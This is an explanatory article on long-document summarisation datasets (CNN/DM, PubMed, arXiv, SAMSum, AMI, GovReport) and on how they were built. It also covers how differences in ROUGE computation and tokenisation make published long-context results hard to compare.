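# Long-document summarisation benchmarks and what they show about long-context modelling

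## Why summarising long documents became a test of long-context models

Automatic summarisation is the task of turning a text into a much shorter one that keeps its main ideas. It is useful because most people have more reports, papers and meeting notes than they have time to read. From 2018 on, researchers who built neural networks for long texts also used summarisation to show that their models worked. Many had their models summarise scientific papers and reported how closely the summaries matched the papers' abstracts. They took a closer match as a sign that the model made better use of a long text.

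### The task and its terms

The text that a system summarises, called the source, may be an article, a chat or a meeting transcript. Researchers grade the system's summary by comparing it with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same source. For a scientific paper, the reference is normally the paper's abstract. The usual score is ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that the two summaries share.

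An extractive system copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive system writes new ones. Celikyilmaz, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* that writing new sentences takes some ability to rephrase and condense. Copied sentences stay true to the source but include unnecessary words, so new sentences can be more concise, though they can also be wrong. Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization*, also describe hybrid systems, which first select the important passages and then rewrite only those. Hybrids are more common for long sources, partly because the rewriting model often cannot process the whole text.

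The amount of text a model can take in is measured in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens before the model processes it, and different tokenisers split the same text differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for a language model, equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words on the company's current tokeniser and about 750,000 on its earlier ones. The same document therefore has about a third more tokens on the newer tokeniser, and token counts from papers that use different tokenisers are only roughly comparable.

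The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. The input limit is the maximum number of source tokens researchers give it in an experiment, which may be far smaller. If the source is longer, they usually truncate it, keeping the beginning and discarding the rest.

### Why early transformers took in so little text

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Their central operation is self-attention, in which the model scores each token against every token in the input, converts the scores into weights, and builds a new representation of the token as a weighted sum of information from all positions. Information can therefore pass between any two tokens in one step, however much text separates them. Recurrent networks, the earlier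 standard, process tokens one after another, so information from the first token has to be preserved through every later step. In this respect, transformers seem ideal for long documents.

The problem is that an input of n tokens needs n × n scores, so doubling the text quadruples the number of scores. The table shows the calculation for 1,024 tokens, a common early limit, and for 16,384 tokens, a length advertised for later models. It assumes two bytes of memory per score and a model with 12 layers, each computing 12 separate sets of scores.

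| | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in one table | 1,048,576 | 268,435,456 | 256-fold |
| Memory for one table | 2 MiB | 512 MiB | 256-fold |
| Memory for all 144 tables | 288 MiB | 72 GiB | 256-fold |

Because the text is 16 times as long, the tables are 256 times as large. During training, a straightforward implementation holds all 144 tables in memory at once for every document it processes in parallel. In *Longformer*, Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) measured the memory use of full self-attention and found that on long sequences it exceeded the memory of the graphics processors of the time.

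The 256-fold figure overstates the growth in total computing time, because part of the work grows only in proportion to length. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the time for self-attention as on the order of n²d + nD², where d and D are the widths of the vectors the model uses. The second term comes from operations on each token separately. With both widths at 1,024 and constant factors ignored, going from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens multiplies the computation by 136. For short inputs, the second term dominates and the quadratic growth hardly matters. Vaswani and colleagues were translating single sentences, which usually had fewer tokens than their vectors had dimensions, and at that length self-attention needed less computation than recurrence. They already suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood of each token for very long inputs.

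Part of the memory problem came from how self-attention was implemented. *Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory* (2021) shows how to compute exactly the same result without storing the full tables, although the computing time stays quadratic.

Model builders of the late 2010s limited computation by keeping inputs short. BERT, a pretrained transformer on which many later systems drew, took at most 512 tokens. *BERT* (2018) describes longer sequences as "disproportionately expensive". Its developers ran 90% of the training steps on sequences of 128 tokens and used 512 only for the last tenth, which they needed to train the position embeddings, the vectors that mark where in the sequence a token stands. Such a model has no vector for position 513, so it cannot process a longer sequence. BART, which led several summarisation benchmarks when it came out, had a limit of 1,024 tokens. In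 2022, Koh and colleagues found that most of the best summarisation systems still had limits between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

Anyone with a document longer than a model's input limit needed a workaround. Beltagy and colleagues list three: truncate the document, cut it into chunks and combine the results, or have one system retrieve relevant passages for a second. All three can lose information, and chunking can lose the connections between chunks. They instead used sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others, so computation grows in proportion to length.

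### Why summarisation became the test

Testing a model that accepts 16,000 tokens requires a task in which an input that long is useful, and in 2020 researchers had not agreed on one. *SCROLLS* (2022), a paper that introduced a set of long-text tasks, compares the state of evaluation at the time to a "Wild West" and groups the common practices into three categories.

Some groups reported perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Perplexity is easy to compute on any text, but the next token depends mostly on the few sentences before it. In some experiments, hiding distant tokens from a model or giving them less weight improved its perplexity, so the measure is a poor guide to how well a model uses long contexts.

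Others used Long Range Arena, a suite of five classification tasks. Only two involve natural language, and their inputs are long only because the designers fed in the text byte by byte. The designers also cut each example off at 4,000 bytes, which is under 1,000 words.

Summarisation was the remaining option, and it had advantages over both. The source documents are naturally long. Writing a good summary should require reading the whole document, or at least more than the opening. The most popular datasets, PubMed (biomedical papers) and arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), were also large and ready to use.

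Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) had built those two datasets for *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents*. They chose scientific papers because papers are long, follow a standard structure and come with a summary, the abstract. The abstract matters most in practice, because neural summarisers have many parameters and so need a great many examples to learn from, and most research groups could not afford to pay people to read and summarise that many papers. Cohan and colleagues collected about 133,000 pairs of papers and abstracts from PubMed and 215,000 from arXiv.

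They also argued that the task should reward a model that covers the whole source, because an abstract typically states the problem, methods, results and conclusions, which the paper treats in separate sections. A model that has seen only the introduction should miss most of that. However, their own system, the first model for this test, took in at most 2,000 tokens, with up to 500 from each of four sections. The average arXiv paper in their collection had nearly 5,000 words, so the system left more than half of a typical paper unread.

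### What counts as long

The meaning of "long" has changed considerably in this literature. In 2018, Celikyilmaz and colleagues presented their system as a way to represent long documents and tested it on news articles, including CNN/DM, a collection from CNN and the Daily Mail. They truncated each article to 800 tokens and divided it among several encoders, the parts of the network that process the input. Koh and colleagues counted an average of 774 tokens per CNN/DM article, so an article of average length fitted without truncation. Also in 2018, Cohan and colleagues called these articles relatively short.

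By 2022, news articles were considered short documents. Koh and colleagues list CNN/DM among the short-document datasets and set the threshold for a long-document dataset at an average source length of about 3,000 tokens. They define a document as long if the best current systems for ordinary documents cannot handle it without some new technique, so the label depends on what systems can do more than on human readers. They concede that this may confuse people, since the same article can be long one year and short a few years later, but the definition keeps the term tied to an unsolved technical problem.

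By 2026, the average paper in the standard long-document datasets no longer counts as long under the 2022 definition. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic gives a million for Claude Fable 5.1. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) also gives up to a million, and lists documents for summarising as an example input. Koh and colleagues counted 6,446 tokens in the average arXiv paper, so about 140 such papers would fit into GPT-6 Astra's input, though the exact number depends on the tokeniser.

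A larger context window lets a model take in more of a long document, but it doesn't make it easier to decide what belongs in the summary. Koh and colleagues point out that a reader will accept only so long a summary, whatever the length of the source, so the summary of a long document has to leave out proportionally more. People also disagree about what is important in a text, and a text that covers more subjects gives them more to disagree about. The size of a window also doesn't show how well a model uses what is in it.

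### From a higher score to better long-context modelling

Long-context modelling here means using information from anywhere in a long input and combining parts that lie far apart. Papers on new architectures have often inferred this ability from summarisation scores. For example, the sparse-attention model in *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) handles inputs up to eight times longer than was previously possible on similar hardware. The paper reports that the model drastically improves results on question answering and summarisation "as a consequence of the capability to handle longer context".

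For summarisation, that inference has three links:

1. The reference summary depends on material that lies beyond a short window.
2. The model uses that material.
3. ROUGE registers the use.

For example, the abstract of a 6,000-token paper on a clinical trial might include the sentence "the drug halved relapse rates", with the full result reported around token 5,000. A model given the whole paper would get a higher ROUGE score against that abstract than a model given only the first 1,024 tokens, which don't include the full result.

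The first link fails if the introduction already states the finding, as introductions often do. The short-window model can then write the sentence without the results section, so the longer window doesn't help here. Koh and colleagues expected truncation to seriously harm performance on long documents, because the keywords of the reference summaries are spread more evenly through these sources than through news articles. That is a reasonable guess, but a keyword in the results section may well occur in the introduction too, and then a truncated source still contains it.

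Suppose the result appears only at token 5,000. The second model receives it but may still draw mainly on the opening pages, a tendency known as position bias. Its higher score could then come from something unrelated to length, such as more parameters, more training data or more careful tuning. Comparing two different models doesn't separate these factors from the effect of length, so running one model at several input limits is much more informative.

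Scores based on word overlap can favour a wrong summary over a correct one. Suppose the reference sentence is "the drug halved relapse rates". A model that writes "the drug doubled relapse rates" matches four of the five words but gets the finding wrong, while the correct paraphrase "patients who took it fell ill again half as often" matches none. The *SCROLLS* paper, which uses the overlap measure ROUGE for its summarisation tasks, acknowledges that it may undervalue paraphrases.

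If any of the three links fails, a higher score does not show better long-context modelling. A flat score is no easier to interpret. A model may use the last pages of a paper well and still not score higher, because those pages were not needed for the abstract or because ROUGE could not measure the difference.

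## How the five datasets were built and how long their documents are

The reference summaries in the five standard datasets come from different sources. In CNN/DM they are the bullet points that news sites publish with their articles, and in PubMed and arXiv they are the papers' abstracts. For SAMSum, linguists invented chats and language experts summarised them. For AMI, annotators summarised staged business meetings. The documents also differ widely in length, from about 94 tokens for an average chat to many thousands for an average arXiv paper, so only some of the datasets can test long-context modelling.

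### CNN/DM

CNN/DM began as a reading comprehension test in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015). CNN and the Daily Mail both published each article with a few bullet points that summarised parts of it in new words. Hermann and colleagues removed one name at a time from a bullet point and had a model work out the missing name from the article. They made roughly a million questions this way from about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, dating from April 2007 to April 2015. They left out articles of more than 2,000 tokens.

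A model could answer some of these questions without the article. In a Daily Mail article, for example, "Can fish oils help fight prostate" almost certainly continues with "cancer". To prevent such guesses, Hermann and colleagues replaced names and similar terms with numbered markers and shuffled the numbers each time a model loaded the article.

A year later, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) turned the reading test into a summarisation dataset for *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*. They wanted longer references than the single sentences in existing datasets. They changed the original script slightly to put all of an article's bullet points back in order, and treated each as one sentence of the reference. In their training set, the average article has 766 words, and the average reference has 53 words in just under four sentences.

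One example from Nallapati and colleagues is a CNN report about a director who has left a superhero film. The reference summary has three bullet points: the director will no longer make the film, the cause was "creative differences", and the film has a release date. They ran their experiments on the anonymised version of the data, which replaces names with markers and digits with zeros, so the release year appears as 0000.

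See, Liu and Manning (2017) returned to the plain text in *Get To The Point* because it needs no such preparation. They count an average of 781 tokens per article and 56 per reference, and warn that their scores are not strictly comparable with those on the anonymised articles. The same problem arises when comparing a recent CNN/DM score with one from 2016 if the two papers used different versions. The number of training pairs also varies slightly, from 287,226 in *Get To The Point* to 287,112 in *Abstractive Summarization Improved by WordNet-based Extractive Sentences* (2018), because 114 of the articles were empty. This hardly affects comparisons, as the test set has stayed at about 11,490 articles, all from April 2015.

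A bigger problem is that the bullet points are not really summaries. According to *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016), an article usually has three to five, each highlighting one aspect of the story. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of problems in the evaluation of generated text, points out that nothing requires such references to be faithful to the article. If a bullet point contains something that the article doesn't, a system can match it only by luck or by making things up. The survey also cites an experiment in which raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference.

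Some document-summary pairs are broken. Koh and colleagues quote a rate of 4.19% for CNN/DM from *Neural Text Summarization* (2019). They treat this figure as a lower bound because it comes from simple automatic rules that catch only obvious faults.

### PubMed and arXiv

Cohan and colleagues could use the abstracts as references, but they had to turn the rest of each paper into clean text to serve as the source, which is harder than it is for news. For arXiv, they did the following:

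1. They discarded very long documents, such as theses, and very short ones, such as tutorial announcements, along with any that had no abstract or no sections.
2. They converted the LaTeX files, in which the papers' authors mark up headings and formulas, into plain text with a program called Pandoc. This kept the section headings.
3. They deleted figures and tables.
4. They replaced formulas and citations with special tokens.
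5. They looked for the section that concludes the paper, under common names such as "conclusion", "concluding remarks" or "summary", and cut everything after it.

The treatment of PubMed differs mainly in that it didn't start from LaTeX.

These steps remove content from the papers. If a medical paper reports a survival rate in a table and repeats it in the abstract, but never in the running text, the number is in the reference and not in the source. No model can derive it from the source, whatever its context window. The steps also remove formulas from both the source and the reference. Cohan and colleagues print the abstract of a computer science paper on hash tables, a way of storing data for fast lookup. The abstract reports a constant worst-case lookup time at "a relatively high load factor", followed by a bracketed placeholder in place of the figure. A system gets credit for writing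 the placeholder, even though it tells a reader nothing. The loss is probably worse in mathematics and physics, where the main result is often a formula.

Cohan and colleagues write that they kept about 3% of PubMed and 5% of arXiv for testing, and the same shares for validation. *LongT5* (Guo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a transformer for long inputs, instead lists test sets of 6,658 of 133,215 PubMed papers (5%) and 6,440 of 215,913 arXiv papers (3%). The original paper may have swapped the two percentages.

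The quality of the arXiv references is much more worrying. Koh and colleagues examined 743 references from the test set, sampled at random within six fields, the largest being physics (369) and computer science (140). They found noise in more than 60%, mostly minor errors affecting a sentence or two. But in more than 15% of the references, at least half of the text contains errors, and they call these unreadable. If that rate holds for the whole test set, roughly 1,000 of its 6,440 references are unreadable.

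To find the cause, they looked up the originals by arXiv identifier. In many cases, the dataset's version was missing content or cut a sentence off where the original had a line break. They suspect that the bulk conversion with Pandoc introduced these errors, so the scientists' own abstracts were probably fine.

A good summary loses points against a reference with half its text missing, but every system is scored against the same references, so much of the damage lowers all the scores together. The faults can still bias a comparison of two systems, because the training references went through the same conversion and presumably have the same faults. A model trained on them may learn to write broken sentences that match the broken references, a kind of overfitting that Koh and colleagues warn about. A model that has never trained on the dataset will write whole sentences and may score lower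 for it. The survey's annotators worked only on arXiv, and PubMed papers didn't go through the LaTeX conversion, so the 60% may not apply to PubMed.

Authors write abstracts partly to attract readers, and even an intact abstract can leave out important information. Koh and colleagues found that, except in quantitative biology, the arXiv abstracts do not discuss the limitations of the research, which most researchers would want to know about. A system that includes the limitations in its summary therefore gets no credit for them and may lose points for the extra words.

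### SAMSum

Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019), at Samsung's research institute in Poland, wanted to summarise messenger-app chats. They explain in *SAMSum Corpus* that they found no suitable existing collection, because chat-room logs were too technical, comment threads and meeting transcripts were too long, and film dialogue lacked context.

Linguists fluent in English invented chats like the ones they wrote every day, with a similar mix of topics: gossip, plans to meet, politics and university assignments. The chats could include slang, emoticons and typos. One person wrote all the parts in each chat. Language experts then wrote one summary per chat, which had to be rather short, pick out the important information, name the speakers and use the third person.

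Invented chats may not resemble real ones. Gliwa and colleagues had two linguists check 50 of them, and both accepted 94% as plausible messenger chats that a person could sensibly summarise. In a similar check on the existing collections, the linguists agreed that only 28% of the dialogues looked like messenger chats. The check was small, and linguists also wrote the invented chats, but the gap is large. Because the chats are invented, the dataset also contains nobody's private messages.

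In the paper's example, Blair reminds Chuck that they are seeing the wedding planner after work. Chuck asks where, Blair names a restaurant, and Chuck admits to dreaming about its seafood tagliatelle. The reference summary states who is meeting the planner, when and where, and adds that the tagliatelle there is very good. To write the first part, a system has to combine three messages, one of which is only a place name. That takes some understanding of dialogue, but the messages are adjacent. The second part presents Chuck's enthusiasm as a fact about the restaurant, which a strict checker of factual consistency might not accept.

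SAMSum has 16,369 chats: 14,732 for training, 818 for validation and 819 for testing. Gliwa and colleagues give their length as 3 to 30 utterances. A recount in *Who speaks like a style of Vitamin* (2021) confirmed this for the validation and test chats, but found that the training chats range from 1 to 46 turns, with an average of about 11. The average chat has 94 tokens, according to *CADS*, a review of research on dialogue summarisation by Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), who also found SAMSum to be one of the few widely used datasets in that field. It is useful for testing how well a model follows a conversation, but its chats are too short to show anything about long-context modelling.

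### AMI

The AMI corpus contains about 100 hours of recorded meetings. Summarisation research mostly uses 137 of these meetings, totalling about 65 hours, which follow a common scenario described in *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2022). Four people play employees of an invented electronics company: a project manager, a marketing expert, a user interface designer and an industrial designer. They develop a new television remote control over a series of unscripted meetings, each lasting 15 to 45 minutes.

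Annotators then wrote a summary in up to four parts, each of up to 200 words: a general description, the decisions, the problems and the actions to take. In one meeting, a participant suggests that "you can have like the broccoli squishy thing", and the summary includes the sentence "Some part of the casing will be made of a spongy material." The summaries typically read like minutes, while the meeting talk is full of repetitions, false starts and half-finished sentences.

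Many systems also work from transcripts made by speech recognition. Shang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Abstractive Meeting Summarization with Multi-Sentence Compression and Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, report a word error rate of 36% for these transcripts. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so 36% means more than one error for every three spoken words. Shang and colleagues note that many words in the references never occur in the transcripts, which lowers ROUGE scores. They report results for both these and manual transcripts. A paper that gives an AMI score without saying which transcripts it used omits important information.

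The 137 meetings are very few for training a neural network. In *A Hierarchical Network for Abstractive Meeting Summarization with Cross-Domain Pretraining*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020) used 100 for training, 17 for validation and 20 for testing. To make up for the shortage, they first trained their model on news articles made to resemble meetings. They took four articles at a time, treated each as a speaker and shuffled the sentences.

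A test set of only 20 meetings also makes small differences hard to interpret. Suppose a system's ROUGE score has a standard deviation of 5 points across documents. Its average over 20 meetings has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.06 for the 6,440 papers in the arXiv test set. Scoring two systems on the same meetings cancels some of this variation when they are compared, but a one-point lead on AMI could still easily be due to chance.

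All the AMI meetings are also about the same product, a remote control. Zhu and colleagues tried a baseline that ignores the meeting and outputs the summary of a random training meeting. It scored 43.2 on ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. The summariser that See and colleagues had built for news scored 40.8 with the transcripts as input, and Zhu and colleagues' own model scored best, at 53.0. A system can get a decent ROUGE-1 score without using AMI's long transcripts because the same roles, product and phrases turn up in every meeting. On ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, the news summariser scored higher than the random summary, 14.9 to 12.2.

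Rennard and colleagues add two reservations about realism. Most of the participants didn't know each other, and they followed a tightly designed scenario, so the meetings are more orderly than real office meetings. The participants also used slides and prototypes, and the transcripts don't record what was on the slides being discussed.

Papers give different sizes for these transcripts. Zhu and colleagues report an average of 4,757 words and 289 turns. *ESSumm* (Wang, 2022), a paper on summarising speech directly from audio, reports an average length of 6,008 and 536 turns for the same number of meetings. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from a different way of dividing the talk into turns or a different version of the transcripts.

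A few papers use the name AMI for a different task. *Abstractive Dialogue Summarization with Sentence-Gated Modeling Optimized by Dialogue Acts* (2018) wrongly states that the corpus has no summaries. It cuts the meetings into pieces of about 50 words and uses the topic labels, which have a maximum length of 26, as references. Scores on that task are not comparable with scores on whole meetings.

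AMI is still in use. *Dialogue Summarization with Emotion Dynamics Using Topic- and Participant-Centric Decomposition* (2026) reports that AMI meetings average 568 tokens per topic, or just under three minutes of talk. Almost any model can handle that length, so a system that summarises one topic at a time avoids the long input.

### GovReport

Later experiments also use GovReport, which *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization* (2021) introduced. It has 19,466 reports on public policy, 12,228 from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and 7,238 from the Congressional Research Service. Experts wrote the GAO summaries, usually under fixed headings for why the GAO did the study, what it found and what it recommends. All but three of these summaries include the findings, but only 29% include recommendations. An average report has 9,409 tokens by Koh and colleagues' count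 and 9,616 in *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching* (2025), and its summary has about 600. GovReport's documents are longer on average than those in any of the five datasets when counted the same way. *MMLongBench* (2025) points out that the GAO prints the summary on the opening pages of the report, so anyone who builds sources from the original files has to remove those pages, or a model can just copy the summary.

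### How long the sources are

The table compares the five datasets. The lengths for CNN/DM, PubMed and arXiv are token counts from Koh and colleagues, and the AMI lengths come from Zhu and colleagues. For SAMSum, the chat lengths come from Kirstein and colleagues and the summary lengths from *Who speaks like a style of Vitamin*. The papers didn't all count in the same way, so small differences between rows mean little.

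| Dataset | Genre | Pairs | Test set | Average source length | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | News articles | 311,971 | 11,490 | 774 | 55 |
| PubMed | Biomedical papers | 133,215 | 6,658 | 3,143 | 208 |
| arXiv | Papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 215,913 | 6,440 | 6,446 | 242 |
| SAMSum | Invented chats | 16,369 | 819 | 94 | 23 |
| AMI | Staged meetings | 137 | 20 | 4,757 | 322 |

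Other papers give quite different average lengths for arXiv. Cohan and colleagues report 4,938, Koh and colleagues 6,446 and Guo and colleagues 10,720. These figures measure the same documents in different units. The lowest is in words, and the highest is in tokens from a SentencePiece tokeniser, which splits text into pieces from a fixed list of 32,000. A common word is usually one piece, while a rare technical term may take four or five.

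This would explain why the count rises most for the most technical texts. Guo and colleagues' average length is 27% higher than Koh and colleagues' for CNN/DM articles, 51% higher for PubMed papers and 66% higher for arXiv papers. The placeholders for formulas probably add to the arXiv figure, since a tokeniser is likely to split each into several pieces. They may also partly explain why Koh and colleagues' arXiv count is 31% above the original word count, while the two PubMed counts differ by only 4%. None of the papers breaks the difference down, so this is a guess.

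Measuring document length in words instead of tokens can change the conclusion of an experiment. The average arXiv paper has 4,938 words, but with the tokeniser that Guo and colleagues used, an input limit of 8,192 tokens would cut more than 2,500 tokens from a paper of average length, or nearly a quarter of its text. A source length is only useful for setting a model's input limit if it is counted with that model's tokeniser.

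Document lengths also vary widely around these averages. Guo and colleagues found that half of the arXiv papers have fewer than 8,519 tokens, but a tenth have more than 20,170, and the longest has 378,825. One PubMed document has 452,915 tokens, nearly 100 times the dataset's average. Cohan and colleagues meant to remove excessively long documents, but some evidently remained.

Of the five datasets, only SAMSum fits comfortably within an input limit of 1,024 tokens. The median CNN/DM article fits, at 894 tokens, but a tenth of the articles have more than 1,659. The limit covers about a fifth of an average PubMed paper, a tenth of an average arXiv paper and at most about the first fifth of an AMI meeting.

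The longest input that Guo and colleagues tried for summarisation was 16,384 tokens. All CNN/DM articles fit within that limit, as do well over nine tenths of PubMed papers and an average GovReport document. The AMI meetings should fit as well, because the 2026 measurements by topic imply about 200 tokens per minute of talk, or around 9,000 for a 45-minute meeting. Most arXiv papers also fit, but an experiment with this limit truncates more than one in ten of them, even though their average length is well below it.

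Every document in these datasets fits in current context windows. Even the longest PubMed document takes up only about half of GPT-6 Astra's input limit. Researchers who truncate the documents today do so to save computation or to compare input limits.

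## Computing ROUGE and comparing published scores

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004, together with a Perl script that computes it. The script has about twenty options, and other programs don't always give the same results as the script, so two papers can report different scores for the same summaries. On scientific papers the difference can exceed ten points, which is more than most gains that researchers attribute to longer inputs.

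### The formulas

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams, or sequences of n consecutive words, that a system's summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses word pairs. The count gives three numbers:

- Recall = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference summary
- Precision = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the system's summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

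If an n-gram occurs several times, the number of matches is the smaller of its counts in the summary and the reference. A summary that repeats "patients" five times gets credit for one match if the reference has the word once. Papers usually multiply the results by 100.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has L words, the reference has m words and the summary has n words, recall is L/m and precision is L/n. F1 combines them as before.

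Papers on AMI often also report ROUGE-SU4, which counts single words plus pairs of words that occur in the same order with at most four other words between them. It is less strict than ROUGE-2, which requires the two words to be adjacent.

Suppose the reference is "the drug reduced pain in most patients". Summary A is "the drug increased pain in most patients", and summary B is "a majority of participants felt less discomfort". All three have seven words, so each summary's precision, recall and F1 are equal to one another.

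| Score | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 6/7 = 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-SU4 | 20/27 = 0.74 | 0 |

Summary A matches every word in the reference except "reduced". It misses two of the six adjacent word pairs, "drug reduced" and "reduced pain", and its longest common subsequence with the reference is "the drug pain in most patients". For ROUGE-SU4, the reference has 20 pairs within the permitted distance and 7 single words. Six of the pairs contain "reduced", so summary A matches 14 pairs and 6 words.

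Summary A is false, and summary B is a fair paraphrase. Real abstracts are less extreme, because two 200-word texts on the same subject always share many words. But the ROUGE formulas still count a reversed finding as a one-word error.

The ROUGE formulas also do not use the source document. A phrase that matches the reference counts the same whether the model found it on the first page or the twelfth, or made it up. Any evidence about long-context modelling therefore has to come from how researchers set up the comparison.

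### Options that change the score

Early evaluations reported only recall, which made sense for DUC 2004, a summarisation evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST cut each summary to a fixed length before scoring, 75 bytes for very short summaries and 665 for short ones, so a system gained nothing by writing more. Without a limit, a system can raise its recall by writing more, because irrelevant words don't lower the score. A summary that contains all seven words of the reference above and 14 irrelevant ones has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5. *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package* (Lin, 2005) explains that version 1.5 of the script added precision and F1 for tests that don't enforce a length.

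F1 is now the sensible choice, but it still depends on summary length. A summary half as long as the reference can't score above 0.67, even if every word matches. A model trained on a dataset learns how long its references usually are, which raises its score without improving its understanding of the source.

A cap on output length can have a similar effect. *The Influence of Data Pre-processing and Post-processing on Long Document Summarization* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2021) limits the output of BigBird, the sparse-attention model of Zaheer and colleagues, to 256 tokens. The average arXiv reference has 292 words, according to *Long Document Summarization with Top-Down and Bottom-Up Inference* (Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2022), so a summary under this cap cannot fully match a reference of average length.

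Dong and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 of 41.94 on arXiv, against the published 46.63. They scored only the first 100 test papers and warned readers not to focus on the absolute values. The small sample probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because if scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across papers, the standard error for 100 papers is only half a point. The cap may explain part of the gap, but their ROUGE-2 was higher than the published score (21.59 against 19.02), so something else probably differed too.

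Stemming cuts words down to their stems, so that "reduces" matches "reduced". With stemming, the correct summary "the drug reduces pain in most patients" gets a ROUGE-1 score of 1, but without it, the summary scores the same as the false summary A. Lin's script stems only if the user asks for it, whereas the sample command in Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), a Python version of ROUGE, turns stemming on.

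The score also depends on how a program splits text into words. If it splits only at spaces, "patients." with a full stop doesn't match "patients" without one, and "follow-up" doesn't match "follow up". The original script can also remove stopwords, common words that carry little meaning. Removing "the" and "in" from the example would lower summary A's score from 0.86 to 0.80. Google left this option out of its package, partly because the original list of about 600 stopwords includes numbers and the names of days and months, which matter in some tasks.

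Google wrote its package to reproduce the results of the Perl script, because some existing Python versions did not. Hugging Face builds its ROUGE function on Google's package, so the two should give the same results with the same options. The Perl script has had errors too; Lin reports that earlier releases of version 1.5 left the last document out of the average. This hardly changes the average over the thousands of papers in the arXiv test set, but on AMI it removes one of only 20 meetings.

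### Two versions of ROUGE-L

The biggest score differences in the long-document literature probably come from ROUGE-L, because two versions share the name. The first, which Google's package calls rougeL, treats each summary as one string of words and finds a single longest common subsequence between the two. The second, rougeLsum, compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the system's summary, collects the words of the reference sentence that are part of any of the longest common subsequences, and adds up the counts over all reference sentences.

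ROUGE-L can be computed over the whole text or sentence by sentence, and only the whole-text version penalises a change in sentence order. Suppose the reference is "the drug reduced pain" followed by "it caused no side effects", and the system writes the same two sentences in the opposite order. Over the whole text, the longest common subsequence is the five-word sentence, so ROUGE-L is 5/9, or 0.56. Sentence by sentence, every word matches and ROUGE-L is 1. An abstract of eight or ten sentences can be rearranged in many more ways, so the two versions usually differ a lot on scientific papers.

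Google's documentation, following Lin, confusingly calls the whole-text version "sentence-level" and the sentence-by-sentence version "summary-level". See and colleagues reported the summary-level version for CNN/DM.

Google's package uses line breaks to separate sentences when it computes rougeLsum. If the model's summary and the reference are each a single paragraph, the package treats each as one sentence, and rougeLsum gives the same result as rougeL. A researcher who correctly chose rougeLsum can therefore still report the wrong number. To avoid this, the package has an option that splits the texts into sentences first.

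### Inconsistencies in published tables

*PEGASUS* (2019) introduced a summarisation model of the same name, which learns from large collections of text by filling in missing sentences. The paper reports ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores of 44.21, 16.95 and 25.67 on arXiv. Zaheer and colleagues list the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores as the "reported" result, but give ROUGE-L as 38.83. On PubMed, the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores also match exactly, while ROUGE-L is 28.25 in one paper and 41.34 in the other. This is the pattern to expect if the two papers used different versions of ROUGE-L.

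On BigPatent, a collection of patents, the two papers report similar scores, 41.66 and 41.75. This would make sense if the patent summaries had no line breaks, because the two versions would then give the same result, but neither paper explains the difference.

The choice of ROUGE-L version could change a conclusion about long inputs. BigBird, which takes up to 4,096 tokens, has a ROUGE-L of 41.77 on arXiv. That is about 16 points above the 25.67 in the original PEGASUS paper, but only about 3 above the 38.83 that the BigBird paper reports for PEGASUS. Most of the longer input's apparent benefit in the first comparison would come from the difference in scoring.

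Dividing ROUGE-L by ROUGE-1 is a quick way to detect such a mismatch. The ratio can't exceed 1, because every word in a common subsequence is also a matching word, and it is fairly stable across similar systems within one dataset.

| System | Dataset | Scores from | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | arXiv | *PEGASUS* | 44.21 | 25.67 | 58% |
| PEGASUS | arXiv | Zaheer and colleagues | 44.21 | 38.83 | 88% |
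| PEGASUS | PubMed | *PEGASUS* | 45.97 | 28.25 | 61% |
| PEGASUS | PubMed | Zaheer and colleagues | 45.97 | 41.34 | 90% |
| Longformer | PubMed | Pang and colleagues | 46.97 | 42.88 | 91% |
| SSN-DM | PubMed | Pang and colleagues | 46.73 | 34.10 | 73% |

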